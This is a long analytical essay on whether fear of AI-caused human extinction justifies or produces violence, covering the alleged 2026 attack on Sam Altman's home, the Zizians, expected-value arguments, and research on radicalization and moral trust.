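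Earlier in 2022 an interviewer had asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying the world. He was willing, with some caveats, to take the bet repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so a person who looks only at expected value never stops. After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22 percent, but the chance that the world still exists is only about 1 in 840.

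On November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, a post titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It cited *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, as did several later posts about the collapse. These posts all criticized naive consequentialism. Even someone who cared only about results should have weighed the harm to the cheated customers, the chance of getting caught and the damage to every cause that had taken the money.

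It is unclear how much this reasoning contributed to the fraud. Bankman-Fried may have believed that he was doing good, or he may have used the language of doing good to cover ordinary recklessness. Yudkowsky would say that the person himself often can't tell the difference. Effective altruists had warned in print against naive consequentialism before 2022, but that did not stop one of the movement's major donors from committing fraud. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord told readers that high stakes and other people's slowness to act were never reasons to abandon their integrity.

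### Would an attack raise or lower the risk?

Someone who relies entirely on expected value still has to judge whether an attack would lower or raise the risk of extinction. Suppose one person believes an attack would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, saving an expected 800,000 lives, and another believes the same attack would raise it by 0.01 points, causing an expected 800,000 deaths. Both figures are unmeasured guesses about the attack's effect, multiplied by the world's eight billion people.

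A third person who can't decide between them might give each a probability. If *p* is the chance that the attack lowers the risk, the expected number of lives saved is 800,000 × *p* − 800,000 × (1 − *p*), or 800,000 × (2*p* − 1).

| Chance that the attack lowers the risk | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 160,000 lives saved |
| 51 percent | 16,000 lives saved |
| 50 percent | No difference |
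| 49 percent | 16,000 lives lost |
| 40 percent | 160,000 lives lost |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 51 percent chance of helping from a 49 percent chance, yet that difference changes the result from thousands of lives saved to thousands lost. Adding a trillion future people makes every figure 126 times as large but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. The table's figures also depend on the possible benefit and damage being equal in size. If the attack could lower the risk by 0.01 points or raise it by 0.03, it would need a 75 percent chance of helping to break even. The table leaves out the people the attack would injure or kill, whose suffering is far more certain than any effect on extinction.

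Advocates who have written about this mostly think an attack would raise the risk of extinction. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a LessWrong post that predates the attack on Altman's home, lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. China's government doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, so it would probably stop talking to any movement linked to such violence, and a treaty without China would be nearly worthless. Governments might start treating AI safety as a security threat and decide policy in secret. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their systems, and their companies might shut out independent auditors. Cautious young researchers might avoid a field that the public associated with terrorism.

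Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives another reason why politicians would back away. In a statement quoted by The AI Daily Brief, he said that once people kill for a cause, leaders who support it "feel like cowards caving to terrorists." *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues more generally that groups are more likely to destroy each other if they expect to have to than if they expect to find a bargain. AI companies that expected such a conflict would be less willing to slow down together.

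The LessWrong post also replies to people who feel they have nothing left to lose. Even if the chance of extinction were already 98 percent, an act that raised it to 99 would add 80 million expected deaths.

These are predictions, and the list looks stronger than it is because many of its items follow from the loss of public and political sympathy. Studies of violent protest provide evidence about that loss but little about how a frightened executive would behave. One reader complained that the post would get no useful criticism because people who favor terrorism were unlikely to correct it. The post's author replied that he had asked two AI systems to look for mistakes. One had told him to set out the best case for violence, but he had refused because he feared people would quote it out of context. His caution is understandable, but readers have seen only one side as a result.

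A harder objection is that peaceful acts can backfire too. Transformer notes that the warnings about extinction that worry today's advocates also inspired Altman to found OpenAI. If those warnings sped up AI, decades of lawful writing may have raised the risk. Someone who refused to act whenever the effect was uncertain would have to give up lobbying as well as violence.

The sensible reply is that uncertainty about an act's effect matters more when the act is sure to hurt someone. A misguided essay injures nobody and can be answered with a better one. But this reply relies on a moral view about harming people, so uncertainty can't by itself explain why violence is different.

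### Which reason to give first

Advocates also disagreed about how to talk about the April attack. Some were uneasy that *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explained at length why violence wouldn't work before saying much about why it was wrong. Others in the field said that trying to murder Altman was of course evil, but that saying so would not dissuade anyone already considering such an attack.

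One reader who felt the unease thought it arose because listeners who can't follow all of a long argument about tactics can't be sure where it might lead next. He suggested a simpler moral argument against violence, that people still need to trust each other at the end of the world, and perhaps need to most then. He said he wasn't certain this was true.

Mowshowitz is impatient with the complaint. He thinks advocates stress that violence won't work because this is less obvious, while almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. He compares critics who demand further assurances to someone who asks a partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then resents having had to ask. His own essay gives both reasons, starting with the moral one.

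Yudkowsky addressed part of his essay to "impressionable young people" who might see themselves as humanity's defenders, and asked them to consider why some accelerationists were taunting them for being peaceful. He argued that if those accelerationists believed attacks would stop AI, they would be afraid of provoking one, and that they taunt because they expect violence to help their own side. This assumes that the taunters have thought about consequences, and many people online haven't. At least one of the posts he reproduced was a joke, and a reader told him that its author had been making the same point as he was.

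His best-known illustration has a similar weakness. He asks how certain a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. No amount of certainty would be enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader agreed with the conclusion but doubted that the example would persuade the people who most needed it. Altman has some influence on AI, so a would-be attacker doesn't see him as unrelated to the problem. The reader proposed a closer comparison, a person so desperate to end cancer that he starts killing cigarette smokers, who have some connection to the disease but whose deaths would cure no one.

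Both sides are guessing how people tempted by violence think. Yudkowsky may be right that a practical argument can persuade some people who would ignore a moral one. But someone convinced that his own attack would be the exception has already rejected the practical argument, and a moral rule may be the only thing that could still stop him.

### If the law refuses to act

The hardest question for advocates is what they would do if every lawful effort failed. Dossier asks when patience with failed institutions becomes "a moral abdication" and says no prominent advocate has answered. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised the same problem, and another replied that in Yudkowsky's view the result would be extinction, "hopefully, dying with some dignity."

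The practical objection to violence would still hold. A state that refused to restrict AI on security grounds would defend the technology, and so would its rivals. The same reader pointed out that attackers would face both the American and the Chinese militaries, and that defeating them would be much harder than winning a vote in Congress. Yudkowsky also argues that violence would fail, writing that a desperate person may offer to sell his soul but "the Devil is not buying."

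Some readers responded with historical examples. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament took up arms against Charles I. This reader thought Parliament's force was legitimate because it defended rules the king had broken, not because Parliament was already part of the state. Others brought up the American Revolution and suggested that if private citizens may never use force, much of what people now admire in history was wrong. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought it strange to say that political violence is never acceptable when states began in violence.

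These examples do show that "never" is too strong a verdict on all of history. In *Thinking seriously about violence*, Andy Masley, who has written in defense of effective altruism, treats the Second World War as the clearest case of justified mass violence. He also calls violence "a portal to hell" and warns that people easily avoid thinking about what it does to its victims.

The precedents don't carry over well to AI. Parliament and the American colonial assemblies could claim to speak for many people and wanted to change who governed their own territory, whereas an assassin represents nobody. Even a successful revolution would change the law in only one country, and Yudkowsky's premise is that it must change in all of them. Another reader argued that political violence makes sense only where people have no other way to bring about change, and Americans who fear AI can still vote, sue,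 protest and run for office.

Readers in other countries have fewer of these options. But a Russian reader reported that, at least before the war in Ukraine, dissidents in his country generally agreed to stay peaceful. They thought the government was better at violence than they were, and that ordinary Russians would never support them if they started it.

Advocates who lose faith in legislatures also have choices besides violence, even if they think extinction is almost certain. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* puts the long-term risk of extinction above 99 percent and urges action from people who expect very advanced AI soon. It advocates blocking the company's entrance, which breaks the law but injures no one.

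Stop AI counts attacks on property as violence, so its rule against violence also forbids sabotage. *You can't trust violence*, an essay from April 2026, defends that broad definition. Fires can kill people inside a building, and sabotage can turn into a fight if the owner uses force to protect his property. The public will also call arson violent, whatever activists call it.

Blockades may fail too. An advocate who keeps to nonviolence then has to accept that humanity might die without his ever having tried violence. Someone who finds this intolerable might want an exception, such as one that allows violence once every lawful means has failed. But each person would have to judge whether that moment had come. As with the unilateralist's curse, the first to act would probably be someone who had given up on lawful means too soon.

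## Whether the belief leads to violence: the attacks and the research

Prosecutors say that a man who feared human extinction from AI attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Critics have also blamed fear of AI for several deaths linked to a small group called the Zizians, and for a security scare at OpenAI in late 2025. The fear seems to have mattered a good deal in some of these cases and very little in others.

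### The attack on Altman's home and OpenAI

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors say he threw a firebomb at Altman's home on April 10. It started a small fire on the driveway gate but injured nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

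Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. He also faces eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

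Most of the evidence about his motive comes from a document that police say he was carrying. Federal prosecutors say that in it he opposed AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and asked others to join him. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said his writings showed hatred for AI and Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

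People can hate AI for many reasons, and federal prosecutors did not mention extinction when they announced the charges. The defense linked the defendant more directly to a fear for humanity. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures to address the danger of AI on humanity," Newsday (2026) reported. He had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online chat server. The fear probably influenced his choice of target. But if Ward is right, the defendant had earlier responded to the same fear peacefully, so the fear alone doesn't explain why he allegedly became violent.

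Ward attributes the alleged attack to mental illness. After a hearing on July 8, she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She had told the court in May that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. In July the court heard that one diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets a court suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. The defense said it wasn't seeking diversion for now.

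Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama spent weeks preparing. At the bail hearing, they complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report, so they could not judge the claim of psychosis. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

Long preparation does not rule out mental illness. In 2015 the psychologists Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with a similar sample who belonged to groups. About 32 percent of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, but only about 3 percent of the group members did. The mentally ill attackers were as likely as the others to plan rationally.

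Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if someone did help him plan the attack, his psychosis would explain less of it.

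In July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. Even a conviction might not establish how much the fear of extinction motivated him. To convict him of attempted murder, a California jury must find that he intended to kill, but it doesn't have to decide why. Ward calls the case "a property crime at best," so the lawyers may argue more about what he meant the fire to do than about what he thought of AI.

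### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose offshoot of the rationalist community, with roughly ten known members. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. Members do not use the name and deny having a clear leader.

Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for 'Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) describes the Zizians as radical vegans and computer experts who see AI as a danger to humanity, and links them to six murders. But two of the six people who died were associates of the group. Curtis Lind, a landlord, shot one of them while being attacked, and the other died in a shootout with the Border Patrol.

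| Date | Who died | Alleged circumstances | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate | Tenants facing eviction attacked Lind in Vallejo, California, and he shot her | Two defendants, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, an associate, killed them at home in Pennsylvania | Prosecutors charged her in June 2026 |
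| January 17, 2025 | Curtis Lind | An associate killed him to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack | One defendant, charged with murder |
| January 20, 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | A shootout followed a traffic stop in Vermont | The surviving suspect pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors seek the death penalty |

The cases have moved slowly. The first trial was due to start in October 2025, but one defendant was not fit to stand trial. In September 2026, the Vermont case had its first hearing in over a year. The most recent murder charges were filed in June 2026 against Michelle Zajko, whom prosecutors accuse of killing her parents, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal firearms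 charge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial.

None of the four victims from outside the group worked in AI. The motives prosecutors have alleged include a rent dispute and silencing a witness. If fear of extinction had motivated the violence, the group would more likely have attacked AI companies.

The group did have a quarrel with organizations that study AI risk. In 2019 LaSota and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. They accused the center and MIRI of misusing donations, discriminating against transgender women, and ignoring animals in their plans for safe AI. Nobody was hurt at the protest.

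Beliefs about AI may still have contributed indirectly. They drew LaSota and some followers to the Bay Area and gave them a reason to think that the fate of all sentient life depended on people like them, which can make an ordinary quarrel feel momentous.

Other ideas in the group seem more closely connected to the violence. LaSota and her followers drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to choose when other people can predict your decisions. They took it to mean that one should never give in to blackmail or other wrongs, whatever the consequences. Someone who applied that rule strictly and saw eviction as blackmail might fight to the death over a rent dispute. Some members also deprived themselves of sleep in an attempt to let one half of the brain sleep at a time, and this probably impaired their judgment.

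Nobody has shown that these ideas caused the killings either. Most people who study decision theory, like most people who fear AI, never attack anyone. The group had cut itself off from the wider community, whose members had criticized its ideas and excluded LaSota from events. By 2022, few people were left who could change its members' minds.

### The alarm over a Stop AI founder

The scare at OpenAI in November 2025 is more relevant to the critics' argument because it involved an established campaigner. Stop AI said one of its co-founders had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The co-founder had also renounced nonviolence, and the other member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group blocked his access to the money, warned the police and expelled him. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside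 their offices, but no attack followed.

These are the group's allegations, and a group in a dispute over money may not describe a former leader fairly. If accurate, they show that a committed advocate can lose faith in nonviolence. Critics can reasonably point out that he helped found a group with a rule against violence and that the rule didn't restrain him.

But he had held his beliefs about AI the whole time he campaigned peacefully. The more recent changes were a quarrel with his colleagues and what they called erratic behavior. The people who raised the alarm also shared his belief. If expecting extinction naturally led people to approve of attacks, some of them might have kept quiet.

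Researchers have seen similar restraint in other movements. In 2019 Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin examined why some British extremists, including animal liberation activists, had used less violence than they could have. They found that members often restrained each other, for instance by arguing that violence was wrong or would reduce support for the group. A movement can therefore spread an alarming belief and still prevent some of the violence that the belief might encourage.

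This works best on people the group knows well. Stop AI's members noticed the change in their co-founder because they worked with him. PauseAI's moderators would have been much less likely to notice a change in someone who had posted only 34 messages. It would be unfair to call such a person a product of the movement, but the movement's rules can't be relied on to keep everyone who reads its material peaceful.

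### The Indianapolis shooting

Also in April 2026, someone shot at an Indianapolis city councilor's home, and a note at the scene was about data centers. People who oppose a data center near their homes usually complain about noise, water and electricity bills. Many of them have no opinion on superintelligence, and some think AI is overrated.

The Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home, which happened in the same month, may not have had a common cause, though both can loosely be called "anti-AI violence." Someone angry about a data center at the end of the street would be just as angry if scientists proved that AI could never cause human extinction. A ban on training superintelligence might not satisfy that person either, since companies could still build data centers to run existing models.

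The two attacks could still be connected in other ways. News of one might encourage another, or both might reflect a wider belief that politicians and companies ignore ordinary complaints about AI. An attacker's note also contains only what he wants people to read. It may leave out a personal grudge, or he may not fully understand his own reasons.

### Research on anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at the University of Bath, sorts hostility to technology into three kinds of grievance. Material grievances concern harm to people's lives, such as lost jobs or polluted neighborhoods. Ontological grievances are about what technology does to human nature, for example by making people dependent on machines. Existential grievances concern survival and include the fear of extinction.

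The Indianapolis note seems to express a material grievance, while Moreno-Gama seems to have had an existential one, a fear for humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, had a mainly ontological grievance. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 because he thought industrial society was destroying human freedom, a motive that did not require him to believe machines would kill everyone.

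Fear of extinction featured in at least one violent campaign before the current alarm about AI. In 2011 a Mexican anti-technology group sent a parcel bomb that injured two academics near Mexico City. The group warned that self-copying nanomachines might consume all life on Earth, the same danger Bostrom had discussed in 2002. It also hated civilization and wanted to defend wild nature, so fear of extinction was only part of its case.

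These examples suggest that one person can have several grievances at once. A worker who loses his job to AI may start reading about extinction because he is already angry at the companies. He might then justify an attack in the name of humanity, which sounds nobler than revenge. Lubrano's categories help describe people's complaints, but they can't show which complaint made someone act.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a study in April 2026 on where such ideas come from. He argues that technology executives' own statements radicalize people. Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman machine intelligence might have this effect. Executives' predictions that AI will take over a great deal of paid work could also feed material grievances.

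People may find a warning that AI could kill everyone more credible from an executive than from an activist. They can dismiss the activist as ignorant or attention-seeking, but the executive knows the technology and has a financial reason to play down its dangers. Unlike the activist, he also admits that he is building it anyway. A listener could take this as a confession and start to see him as a legitimate target.

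To test this claim, researchers would need to know what attackers had read or heard and when, because a man who already wanted to attack Altman might have looked up Altman's warnings to justify himself. The claim would have strong support if attackers had become violent after hearing executives, and similar people who heard only activists had not. There have been too few attackers to make that comparison yet.

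Veilleux-Lepage's argument undermines attempts to blame violence on activists alone. If statements about extinction can radicalize people, chief executives who reach millions of listeners have probably radicalized at least as many people as a small protest group has.

In May 2026 the Soufan Center, a New York research organization that studies security threats, found that online hostility to AI was mostly about economic and local grievances. This suggests that people would be angry at AI companies even if nobody had written about extinction. The finding also gives companies and governments a reason to address complaints about jobs and data centers, whatever they think of the risk of extinction.

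The most common grievance online isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. If, to use invented figures, extinction accounted for 5 percent of hostile posts but people who feared extinction carried out half of all attacks, the number of attacks per post would be 19 times as high for extinction as for all other grievances combined (0.50 ÷ 0.05 is 10, while 0.50 ÷ 0.95 is about 0.53). Of the two American attacks in April 2026, one was linked to extinction and the other to data centers, but two cases are too few to establish a reliable ratio.

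### The New York police label

A New York Police Department assessment uses the name "anti-tech violent extremism" for threats of this kind. A common name can help police forces share information. People who sabotage data centers and people who attack executives may target the same few companies, so a warning about one kind of attack might help protect against the other.

Civil-liberties advocates object that the name could lead police to treat lawful critics of technology as possible terrorists. The word "violent" formally limits the category, but officers who want to find violent people before they act are likely to look in protests and online forums, where nearly everyone is peaceful. People who know the police are watching may also stop criticizing AI companies in public.

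The department's history supports this concern. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it sent plainclothes officers into Muslim neighborhoods to note where people prayed, ate and talked. In testimony made public in 2012, a senior commander admitted that this mapping had not led to a single terrorism investigation in more than six years. The department disbanded the unit in 2014.

The Stop AI episode suggests that a better approach is to act on specific reports about individuals. The group's members told the police that one named person had renounced nonviolence and allegedly committed an assault. They may be less willing to call next time if they think the police regard all of them as suspects.

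### A stated motive and a cause

An attacker can explain his act sincerely and still tell us little about its cause. In 1981 John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan, hoping to impress the actress Jodie Foster, whom he had seen in the film *Taxi Driver*. He gave this reason himself, and a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. Without the film he might never have shot Reagan, but few would say that watching it leads to assassination, because millions of other people saw it and did nothing of the kind.

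Fear of extinction from AI is more closely related to violence than the film Taxi Driver was to John Hinckley's shooting of Ronald Reagan. Someone who holds this fear has an apparent reason to act and can identify people who seem responsible. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama's document, he probably would not have gone to Altman's house without his strong views about AI.

He might have harmed someone even without those views, since a person in a mental health crisis might find another enemy. Several attacks on prominent people in the United States had nothing to do with AI, including the killings of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 and the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discouraging a belief would reduce the total violence if the belief makes peaceful people violent, but if it only redirects violence that would have happened anyway, discouraging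 it would protect one set of victims and endanger another.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them and some people who act have no strong ideology. Some join a radical group to follow a friend, for excitement or to avenge a personal wrong. Their point applies even more strongly to fear of AI, since many people who expect extinction hold no radical opinion about what anyone may do to prevent it.

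A belief can be strongly linked to attacks even if almost everyone who holds it is harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million Americans expect AI to cause human extinction and one of them attacks an AI executive each year, while the rest of the population, about 340 million people, also produces one such attacker each year. Critics could truthfully say that believers are about 340 times as likely as other people to attack, and advocates could truthfully say that 999,999 of the million believers attack nobody in a given year.

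Nobody knows the real rate of such attacks. If the attack on Altman counts as one clear case in one year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about one attack every 40 years to five or six a year. That range is consistent with the attack being either a freak event or the first of many.

Advocates sometimes offer the reassurance that people worried about AI for about two decades with very little violence. This is good evidence that the belief doesn't usually make people violent, but weaker evidence about the future, because the people who hold the belief are changing. Early believers were mostly researchers and readers of long online essays, and many knew each other. If 100 million people came to share the belief and one in a million attacked each year, a rate invented for illustration, there would be 100 attacks a year. Newcomers might be more dangerous than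 the early believers, because fewer would have friends in the movement to talk them out of violence. They might also be less dangerous, because people who hold a common opinion have more lawful ways to act on it and a better chance of winning a vote.

Mental illness also makes it harder to tell whether the belief leads to violence. The subject of a delusion often comes from whatever people are talking about, so a person with psychosis in 2026 might fix on AI much as someone in the 1950s might have fixed on communist spies, and the belief would then be a symptom. But fear can also make an illness worse, and the conviction that everyone will soon die may badly harm someone who already struggles to sleep or think clearly. Moreno-Gama's medical records might show whether his fear of AI came before his illness or grew out of it, although even his doctors may not be able to tell.

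## How the wider public judges the reasoning and the tactics

Most people will never meet someone who campaigns against superintelligence, so they form their opinions from headlines, video clips and news of the occasional attack. They may be judging the belief that AI could cause human extinction, a policy such as a ban, or violence committed in the name of that belief. In American polls, majorities say they fear extinction to some degree and want AI restricted, but few people approve of political violence. An advocate who says the danger is great enough to justify killing may therefore lose listeners who had agreed about the danger.

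### A visible harm and a doubtful benefit

An airstrike on a data center would kill identifiable people immediately. The benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened, and nobody could check afterward whether the strike had prevented it. Someone who already expects extinction may accept that exchange, but to anyone else it looks like killing people because of a prediction.

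Experiments suggest that people doubt such benefits even when the experimenter calls them certain. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 84 people 18 similar moral dilemmas and asked how likely each outcome was. One was the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which pushing a large stranger into a trolley's path would save five workers. On average, participants put the chance that the stranger would die at 86 percent, but the chance that his death would save the workers at only about 69 percent.

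People who thought the rescue more likely were also more willing to make the sacrifice. In a second experiment with 272 people, the researchers told half that the outcomes "will" happen and half that the chance was "100%". In the first group, 36 percent favored pushing the stranger, compared with 43 percent in the second. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, describes another study in which people favored sacrifice less when the outcomes only "might" happen.

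Doubt explains only part of the reluctance to push the stranger. By the first group's average estimates, pushing him would raise the expected number of surviving workers from about 1.3 to 3.4 and lower his own chance of survival from 87 to 14 percent. That is a net gain of more than one life, yet only 24 percent of the group thought pushing was morally better.

### Trust in people who would sacrifice others

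People also judge those who endorse such a sacrifice. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed American participants two strangers' answers to the footbridge dilemma. One would push the man because it is better to save five lives than one, while the other refused because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

Participants then played a game in which they could send some of their money to a stranger. The experimenter would multiply whatever they sent, and the stranger would decide how much to give back, so sending more showed more trust. In a hypothetical version, 219 people sent 63 percent of their money to the stranger who refused to push and 40 percent to the one who would push. Four in five preferred the refuser as a partner. Another 144 people played for real money, each with only one of the strangers,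 and sent 59 percent to the refuser and 40 percent to the one who would push.

People usually prefer those who agree with them, and most participants would have refused to push. But the minority who favored pushing trusted the two strangers about equally, and in one version they expected the refuser to return more money.

In another version, the man would fall through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. The refuser still received more money, but the gap shrank to 67 percent against 56. The researchers also told some participants that the stranger had found the decision very difficult. This made people who chose the sacrifice seem less immoral but did not significantly increase the money they received. An advocate who sounds anguished about an airstrike might therefore seem kinder without seeming much more trustworthy.

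In a conversation with Crockett, published in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the listener's worry that someone who judges every act by its consequences might, under some circumstances, "decide to break the rule in my interaction with you." A listener who hears that saving eight billion lives justifies killing a few people may wonder whether he could be among those killed.

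This distrust can be unfair. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* tested how people behaved when they held the money themselves. Those who had refused to drop the man through the trapdoor seemed more trustworthy to others than those who had agreed, but the refusers were no more trustworthy with the money. People judge a partner by opinions about trolley problems, which are poor evidence of how that partner will treat them.

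Part of the problem seems to be that people find it hard to predict what someone who calculates consequences will do. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports four studies of 1,457 Americans and 81 people from traditional communities in Papua. Participants rated a person who would sacrifice one life to save many as less moral and less predictable. When the researchers made such people seem more predictable, participants no longer judged them less moral, according to Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021).

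The finding helps explain why people are so alarmed when someone justifies violence by his own estimate of the risk of extinction. If he would attack once his estimate passed some threshold, other people couldn't check the estimate or know when it changed. A treaty with published rules should cause less alarm, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that people can live with force they can predict and avoid.

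### Replications and a challenge

Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets repeated the trust experiments in 2017 and confirmed the main result, according to *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. But Bostyn later helped show that the result depends heavily on the dilemma used.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, analyzed 930 people's answers to versions of a new dilemma. Gas is leaking into a hospital room that holds several patients, and a doctor can divert it into a room with one soldier. Most participants favored diverting the gas, and both supporters and opponents trusted people who shared their view. Overall, participants placed more trust in people who endorsed the sacrifice, the opposite of the 2016 result. The researchers had excluded about a third of the original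 1,400 participants, mostly for failing a question that may have been confusing, but including them didn't change this pattern.

Trust in those who would make the sacrifice also rose slightly when the sacrifice saved more patients, but trust depended far more on whether people agreed with making it. If the same holds for AI, pointing to more lives saved won't by itself win over someone who rejects the sacrifice. Advocates who mostly talk to each other may also underestimate how much their reasoning puts off strangers, because the people around them already accept it.

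Leaders who endorse sacrifices seem to lose trust too. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues recruited almost 24,000 people in 22 countries in late 2020 (*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, 2021). Some read about a leader who would accept harm to a few for the general good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first or making everyone carry a tracking device. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in such leaders at 3.35, compared with 4.95 for leaders who refused.

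The result reversed when the question was about sharing medicine and protective equipment with other countries. Leaders who wanted to send supplies wherever they would do the most good scored 4.51, and those who put their own citizens first scored 3.98. The more trusted position here and the less trusted one in the earlier result both rest on the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally. An advocate who talks about protecting people in every country may therefore gain trust, then lose it by proposing something like Bostrom's "freedom tag". The pattern appeared in all 22 countries, but it concerned pandemics, which differ from AI in many ways.

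### The reception of the TIME article

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which proposed bombing rogue data centers to enforce a ban, drew several of these reactions at once. He ranked preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange. Many people might accept that ranking if they were sure that everyone would otherwise die, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But VICE's headline replaced extinction with advanced AI, and described him as preferring nuclear war to that. To readers who don't think advanced AI would lead to extinction, he seemed to prefer nuclear war to better software.

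VICE objected that nuclear weapons exist and have well-known effects, while the danger from AI is hypothetical. It accused Yudkowsky of being willing to kill potentially billions of people to prevent "something that he fears." It also questioned his judgment, recalling that he had once banned discussion on his forum of an imaginary future AI that would torture people who hadn't helped to build it. Readers who can't check a forecast have to judge it mostly by the forecaster's reputation, so the story probably hurt his credibility.

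The prediction alone sounded strange in 2023. The day after the article appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary about the warning that everyone on Earth would die, without mentioning the airstrikes, and his question drew laughter.

A hostile article and a laugh at a press briefing are weak evidence of what ordinary readers thought. Critics also had sound practical objections, such as the risk of war, that have nothing to do with distrust of people who make moral decisions by calculation. But when someone defends such a policy in a few hundred words, many readers will probably remember that it involves bombing and forget the conditions attached to it.

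### Polls on extinction

Fewer people would dismiss the fear of extinction now. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, as warnings from AI researchers filled the news, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the higher figure of 63 percent. Two weeks later the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

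These figures don't show a steady rise, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well be concerned about it but would hardly call it likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two thirds of respondents as seeing a "moderate" risk, which is an even vaguer term.

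YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. The issue may be becoming partisan, which would make it harder to pass a law or ratify a treaty.

Most people are more worried about other harms from AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which covered AI's likely effect in 13 areas of life, people were most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children's safety online and jobs.

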